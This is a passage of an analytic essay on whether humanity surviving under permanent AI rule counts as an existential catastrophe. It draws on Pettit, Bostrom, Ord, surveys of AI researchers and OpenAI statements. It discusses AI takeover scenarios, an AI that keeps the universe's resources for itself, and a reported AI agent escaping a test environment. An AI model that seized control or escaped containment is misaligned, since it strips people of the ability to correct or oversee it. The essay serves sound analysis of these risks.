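| Luck | Whether the ruler interferes only for the right reasons | Acceptable if the limits prevent a serious wrong, but not if they merely save resources |

Good medical care would make the limit on births more severe. If people lived to 80, a stable population of eight billion would have 100 million births a year (8 billion ÷ 80). If the AI's medicine let them live to 800, there would be only 10 million. The share of people under 18 would fall from about 22% to about 2%, and most people would rarely see a child.

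A limit on births is not necessarily unjust in itself. Pettit holds that a basic liberty must be one that everyone can exercise at the same time, and having unlimited children on a finite planet might not qualify. People might vote for a limit and accept it even if they had wanted more children. Pettit's test for such decisions is whether the losing side has good reason to see the result as bad luck rather than the work of a hostile or indifferent ruler. People living under this AI would have no way to find out whether a limit it set was bad luck or the work of such a ruler.

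Suppose the AI also removes the wish for a large family. Complaints stop, and a welfarist who looks only at contentment has to call this an improvement. Cochrane would disagree, because the AI would have set people's aims for them, as the master did for the contented slave. The welfarist view seems clearly wrong here. If it is, contentment alone can't make up for lost freedom, at least when the ruler has caused the contentment.

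The welfarist view is much stronger against Pettit if the AI leaves people's minds alone and lifts both limits. People would live almost exactly as they chose, with better health and no poverty. Many would prefer this to their present lives, and it would be odd to call them slaves in the same sense as people in chains. But they would still have lost the ability to put things right if the AI changed its mind, and neither they nor their descendants could get it back by asking.

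## Whether survival without control counts as a catastrophe

Many researchers would call a future in which eight billion well-fed people live under AI rule an existential catastrophe, the same term they use for human extinction. Someone living in that future might still find it better than life in 2026. Both reactions make sense because the term refers to the loss of humanity's potential, and even a comfortable population may have lost almost all of it.

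### Bostrom's and Ord's definitions

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, calls a risk existential if it threatens to end intelligent life from Earth prematurely or to permanently destroy most of its potential for good. He sorts such catastrophes by whether humanity reaches *technological maturity*, roughly the greatest achievable productivity and control over nature.

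| Bostrom's class | What happens | When a managed human population would belong in it |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before maturity | Never, since people are alive |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | If the AI halted all technology, including its own |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismal and beyond repair | If the AI used the universe for things of little value |
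| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them | If people built a good advanced civilisation first and lost control afterwards |

An AI takeover that people survive would most likely count as a flawed realisation. But Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include AI. One of his examples of a flawed realisation is a world where machines without consciousness replace people. If the machines were conscious and led wonderful lives, people's loss of control might not be an existential catastrophe by his definition. Whether a takeover counts as one therefore depends more on what the AI does with the universe than on how it treats people.

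In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) divides existential catastrophes into extinction, the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and *unrecoverable dystopia*. In the last, civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value." According to the entry on dystopias at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Ord distinguishes three kinds of dystopia by how many of their inhabitants want them.

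An *undesired* dystopia is one that nobody wants but nobody can escape. Gradual disempowerment could end this way if competition forced every company and country to hand its decisions to machines. An *enforced* dystopia is one that some of its inhabitants want and impose on the rest, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. An AI takeover would fit here if the AI counts as an inhabitant. A *desired* dystopia is one that most people want because they are wrong about what is valuable.

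In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes two worlds managed by AI. In the "benevolent dictator" world, people know that an AI runs society by strict rules, and most of them approve. In the "zookeeper" world, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans around, and they feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. If both were dystopias, the first would be a desired dystopia and the second an enforced one.

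It is odd to call the first a dystopia. The lives of healthy people who like their world have a good deal of value, so "little or no value" can only be true compared with what humanity might have achieved. If most people want to live in such a world, the word "dystopia" is easier to defend if the AI made them want it than if they chose it knowing the alternatives.

### When a loss of influence is permanent

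*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. It uses a separate quantity for each condition. *H* is people's influence at a given time, from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). Once a dangerous process is under way, *Q* is the probability that people avoid losing their influence for good.

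People under a foreign occupation that will probably end have a low *H* but a fairly high *Q*, while a rich democracy that was handing its government to machines it could never replace might have a high *H* and a low *Q*. A very low *Q* means that the loss will probably be permanent, but doesn't prove that it will be. Even a thousand years of AI rule wouldn't prove it, since people might regain power in the next thousand.

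By this standard, people need to be able to set the main goals, challenge decisions and change the rules to keep their influence, but they don't have to supervise every machine. The well-fed population doesn't meet this standard because it can only complain.

A harder case is an AI that would give power back if people asked. People would then seem to have a realistic way to regain it, but only through the AI's goodwill. A stricter test is whether they could regain their influence even if the AI changed its mind, and under a superintelligence they probably couldn't.

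Under these definitions, a plague that killed seven billion people but left the rest free and able to rebuild would not be an existential catastrophe, while keeping eight billion people healthy and content forever could be one if they had no say in their future. Many people would find this ranking strange. Anyone who thinks the plague is obviously worse probably cares more about people now alive than about humanity's long-term potential.

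### The value of a billionth of the universe

An AI might spare people and still give them almost nothing else. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose the AI counts killing one person as a loss of 1 point, a star in human hands as a gain of 10, and a star in its own hands as a gain of 1,000. Killing everyone would mean a loss of eight billion points, far more than the solar system is worth to the AI, so it would leave people alive. But it would keep the other stars for itself. The commenter thought an AI had only about a 1% chance of getting motives like these from its training.

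Suppose people ended up with four of the roughly four billion galaxies within reach, or a billionth of the resources. On a scale where extinction scores 0 and a future in which people have everything and use it well scores 1, this outcome scores a billionth if value rises in proportion to resources. If value levels off as resources grow, a simple formula for the score is *x* ÷ (*x* + *k*), where *x* is what people have and *k* is the amount that gives half the greatest possible value.

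| What matters | Score if people keep four galaxies | Score if people keep only the solar system |
|---|---|---|
| Value in proportion to resources | 0.000000001 | About 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Value that levels off, with half reached at one galaxy | 0.8 | About 10⁻¹¹ |
| Value that levels off, with half reached at one solar system | Almost 1 | 0.5 |
| The lives of people now alive, if all survive | About 1 | About 1 |

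The second column of scores may be more realistic. A billionth is roughly the most that Greenblatt expects the AI to give up to preserve Earth, and people would not own that amount afterwards. If they were confined to the solar system, even someone who thinks value levels off at the scale of a galaxy would have to rate their future barely better than extinction. A managed population scores well only if value levels off at a very small scale.

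Value might grow in proportion to the size of a civilisation, because a good life is worth as much to the person living it however many other good lives there are. Or it might level off, because most of what people care about, such as friendship, discovery and art, could be nearly complete in a much smaller civilisation, and further galaxies would mostly add more of the same. Neither argument is decisive, and most people have never had to think about the question.

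The scores for value also assume that the AI does nothing worthwhile with the rest of the universe. If its civilisation were half as good as the best human one, both extinction and disempowerment would score about 0.5 on the proportional view. A takeover would lose half the possible value instead of nearly all of it, though whether any humans survived would still barely affect the total. Someone who counts all sentient beings equally can't assume that a world full of AIs would be worthless, but nobody knows whether the AIs would have good lives or any experiences at all.

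Greenblatt writes that, on typical worldviews, whether people expect an AI takeover to kill 25% of humanity or 90% shouldn't much change what they do now. He thinks that even if nobody died, the future would probably be much less good, because the AI would have the resources. The difference would matter more to someone who cares mainly about people now alive, since it amounts to 5.2 billion deaths (65% of 8 billion).

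The views differ just as widely on what to work on. Suppose a takeover has a 35% chance of happening, which is Shlegeris's ten-year estimate, and would kill half of humanity on average. Guaranteeing that any takeover spared everyone would save 1.4 billion people in expectation (0.35 × 0.5 × 8 billion). Lowering the chance of a takeover by one in a billion would save four. The proportional view reverses the order. If people kept four galaxies, the guarantee would be worth at most 0.35 billionths of the best future, while the reduction in risk would be worth about one billionth, nearly three times as much.

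*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* explains why the survivors' share of resources could matter to them. A superintelligence could fix almost any other problem in human life using few resources, but it could not give people more matter without giving up some of its own. With so little matter, no human mind could ever grow to match the strongest AIs. After the stars burned out, a civilisation with less stored energy would also have to shrink or end sooner. These limits would be a loss to anyone who hopes to live for trillions of years, but they would not trouble most people now alive.

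### Surveys that combine two outcomes

The best-known survey of AI researchers combines extinction and disempowerment in one question. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and asked some of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was about 16%. The results predate most of the recent progress in AI, so researchers might answer differently now.

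A researcher who answered 10% might have been thinking of human extinction, or of a world where everyone survives but machines are in charge. If takeover were the only route to either outcome, Greenblatt's estimate that a quarter of takeovers cause extinction would split the 10% into 2.5% for extinction and 7.5% for survival without power. Other researchers would split it very differently, and their splits can't be determined from the survey.

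The word "similarly" also leaves each researcher to decide how bad disempowerment must be to count. Suppose two researchers both expect a kind AI to rule people forever, but one considers that as bad as extinction and the other considers it a fairly good outcome. They would give different probabilities because only the first would count it.

The answers also depend heavily on wording. Another group of respondents estimated the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcomes. This can't be more likely than AI advances of any kind causing them, yet the median estimate was 10%, twice the median for the broader question. A better survey would include separate questions about extinction, survival without power in good conditions, and survival without power in bad conditions, followed by questions about how bad each would be.

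### What people at AI companies say

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a big AI company who expected an AI to rule humanity permanently and hoped it would be benevolent. This was not the outcome he preferred, but he thought superintelligence could no longer be stopped, and he called AI rule "still much better" than everyone dying, which he feared most. Teslo had found such thinking common in San Francisco after only three weeks there.

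One anonymous remark shows little about how many people in the industry agree, and this one is easy to misread. The employee was comparing AI rule with death, not with a world that stops building superintelligence, because he thought stopping was impossible. So he could dislike the prospect of AI rule as much as any critic does.

The writer Scott Alexander, whom Teslo quotes, goes further and defends one form of *handover*, in which people deliberately give an AI control of their future. If people had built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it shared their values, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Teslo asks how anyone could know that an AI was so benevolent, what would be left of democracy, and when most of humanity would have agreed to the handover. The first question is the most damaging because Alexander's case depends on people judging the AI's benevolence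 correctly the first time.

A few people would accept extinction. Teslo quotes an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis that describes humans as a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. Teslo does not think this view is common, but it shows that people who expect AI to replace human control can disagree about whether that would be bad.

Vie McCoy, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned over the prospect of humans losing control. *OpenAI Researcher Resigns, Warns Humanity Could Be Ruled by Machines* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reproduces the start of McCoy's post on X of 4 December 2026. "I suspect we are on track for permanent human disempowerment," McCoy wrote, adding that the work at OpenAI no longer seemed to be making this less likely. McCoy plans to work full-time on a project called Coevolution.

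McCoy summed up the worry as "p(zoo) rather than p(doom)." People in the AI industry use "p(doom)" for the probability that AI causes human extinction, and according to Teslo many in San Francisco put it at 10% or higher. McCoy uses "p(zoo)" for the probability that people survive under the rule of machines that may treat them lovingly. A separate name is useful because it lets people say which outcome they expect, which the survey did not allow.

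OpenAI's leaders also reject rule by a friendly AI. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman told the New York Times on 18 November that he and president Greg Brockman agree that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea". Altman said this could happen by accident as well as by design.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, describes human control both as a reason to keep building AI and as a reason to limit how far it surpasses people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes its pledge to go without superintelligence if building it "surrenders humanity's control over its own future". The paper calls for AI companies to agree on limits and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each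 one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a warning from Altman and Brockman that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. On their view, giving an AI good values would not be enough to keep humans in control, which is close to the philosophical worry about kind masters.

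It is hard to know how much the commitment will restrain OpenAI. Constantin points out that the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. OpenAI says it temporarily stopped work on its strongest models in September, after an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment, and that the pause put it at a disadvantage to its competitors. The pause is better evidence of good faith than a blog post, but pausing after an accident is much easier than giving up superintelligence for good.

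The statement also doesn't show how Altman and Brockman would rank AI rule against extinction. They consider both worse than not building superintelligence. The anonymous employee could agree with them on that and still disagree about whether people have a choice.

### The case for accepting it

Most people alive today have no noticeable influence over humanity's long-term future. A rice farmer in Galgamuwa can vote, but she can't stop a war between other countries or decide how fast companies develop AI. She was also never going to have a share in any distant galaxies humanity might settle. Under a kind AI, she would lose what little influence she had, but gain good medical care and a secure income.

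The usual reply is that small individual powers add up. One vote rarely decides an election, but taking away everybody's vote changes how a country is run. This is true, but it shows only that collective power is useful to people. A defender of AI rule can answer that a reliably kind ruler would serve their interests better.

Human control is not safe either. People could impose a dystopia of their own or fight a nuclear war, and an AI in charge might prevent both. Human rule has also been very bad for most farmed animals. If an AI closed factory farms and treated people decently, someone who cared about chickens as well as humans could reasonably call the change an improvement. This argument is stronger than it first appears, but it depends on an AI that cares more about chickens than humans do, and nobody knows how to ensure that an AI would care even about humans.

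People who hold this view should want developers to make sure that AI cares at least slightly about humans, and should worry less about who ends up in charge. They also have a reason to want superintelligence sooner, because about 60 million people die each year and it might be able to save most of them. If it could save everyone it didn't kill, a ten-year delay would mean 600 million preventable deaths, or 7.5% of humanity.

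A long delay could still be worthwhile for people now alive. With a 35% chance of a takeover that kills half of humanity, about 17.5% would die in expectation. If 7.5% died during a ten-year delay, waiting would break even if it lowered the chance of takeover to about 22% (0.075 + 0.925 × 0.5 × 0.216 ≈ 0.175). If ten years of safety research could lower the chance further, even someone who cared nothing about distant galaxies or freedom should prefer to wait.

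### The case for calling it a failure

The best reason to call a future without human control a failure is that nobody could correct it. Human tyrannies have ended because the tyrant died, lost a war or faced a revolt. An AI ruler need not die and could be too strong to overthrow. If it had a slightly wrong idea of a good human life, people would live with that mistake for as long as it ruled, and the mistake might not become visible for a few centuries.

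A comfortable life under such a ruler could also leave people less able to run their own affairs. The Intellectualist cites Alexis de Tocqueville, who in 1840 imagined a government that would foresee its citizens' needs, keep them secure and spare them life's burdens. He feared it would keep them in perpetual childhood. Tocqueville was writing about democracies, where citizens could still vote the government out.

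Consent is another problem. A few thousand people at AI companies might make a decision that binds everyone else and their descendants. Even if it turned out well, the rest of humanity could fairly complain that nobody had asked them. A worldwide vote would answer much of that complaint, but later generations would still be unable to reverse the decision.

On the proportional view, whether survival without control counts as a catastrophe depends on how much people lose. Nesov concludes that if AI would give people a small fraction of the universe within ten years, they might do far better to wait, even for a thousand years, until they could build superintelligence without losing the rest. He rejects the objection that some other disaster might destroy humanity in the meantime, arguing that nearly all the serious dangers over such a period come from people, and that a world able to enforce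 a lasting pause on AI could probably control those too.

That reasoning is only partly convincing. Governments could limit superintelligence by watching a small number of very large data centres, but a small laboratory might be enough to make a dangerous virus. Success in limiting superintelligence is therefore some, but not strong, evidence of an ability to deal with dangerous viruses. Nesov is more convincing in saying that ten years is a very short time over which to judge a decision about the whole future.

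People who consider a future managed by AI a failure, even if humans survive, should put nearly all their effort into preventing a takeover rather than making one gentler. If they object to domination as well as to lost resources, they should also oppose deliberately handing control to an AI that everybody considers kind. They have reason to support enforceable limits like those Altman and Brockman propose, and to insist on the details the two left out.

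### Better than extinction, but not a goal

A person can think that living under AI would be far better than dying and still want to avoid it. This middle view is probably the most sensible one, but it covers a wide range of opinions. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that people must either hand power to a kind AI and certainly survive, or try to keep control and go extinct if they fail. If a managed future scores *v* on a scale from 0 (extinction) to 1 (survival with control), handing over power is better whenever *v* is higher than the chance of keeping control.

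Someone who would accept a 1% chance of extinction to stay in control, but not a 50% chance, gives the managed future a score between 0.5 and 0.99. Someone who accepts the proportional view would take the gamble even if the chance of keeping control were only one in a million. Someone who thinks people have no chance of keeping control should hand it over if they give the managed future any score above zero. The employee Teslo met seems to reason this way, so evidence that a pause was feasible might change his mind without any argument about the value of freedom.

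The choice is artificial, because nobody can be certain that an AI is kind, and because people may be able to avoid building superintelligence. Adding the option not to build it makes the middle view more cautious. Someone who scores a managed future at 0.8 and a world without superintelligence at 0.9 would rather wait than hand over control. Assuming that losing control meant extinction, they would build superintelligence only if the chance of keeping control were above 90%. They could accept a much higher chance of losing control if that usually led to a managed future instead.

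On the middle view, most effort should go into preventing a takeover and some into making survival more likely if prevention fails. Developers could try to make AI systems care somewhat about people while still relying on other safeguards. They could also build a record of keeping promises to AI systems, so that a system tempted to seize power would have a reason to bargain instead. Greenblatt thinks impatient AIs in particular might accept such deals, because they care less about resources they could use only in the distant future.

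People can become less willing to look for something better when they have a tolerable fallback, as the untried fence at Simon's Town suggests. People at AI companies who are sure that nobody can stop superintelligence may also settle for the fallback, since they have little reason to help arrange a pause they think is impossible.
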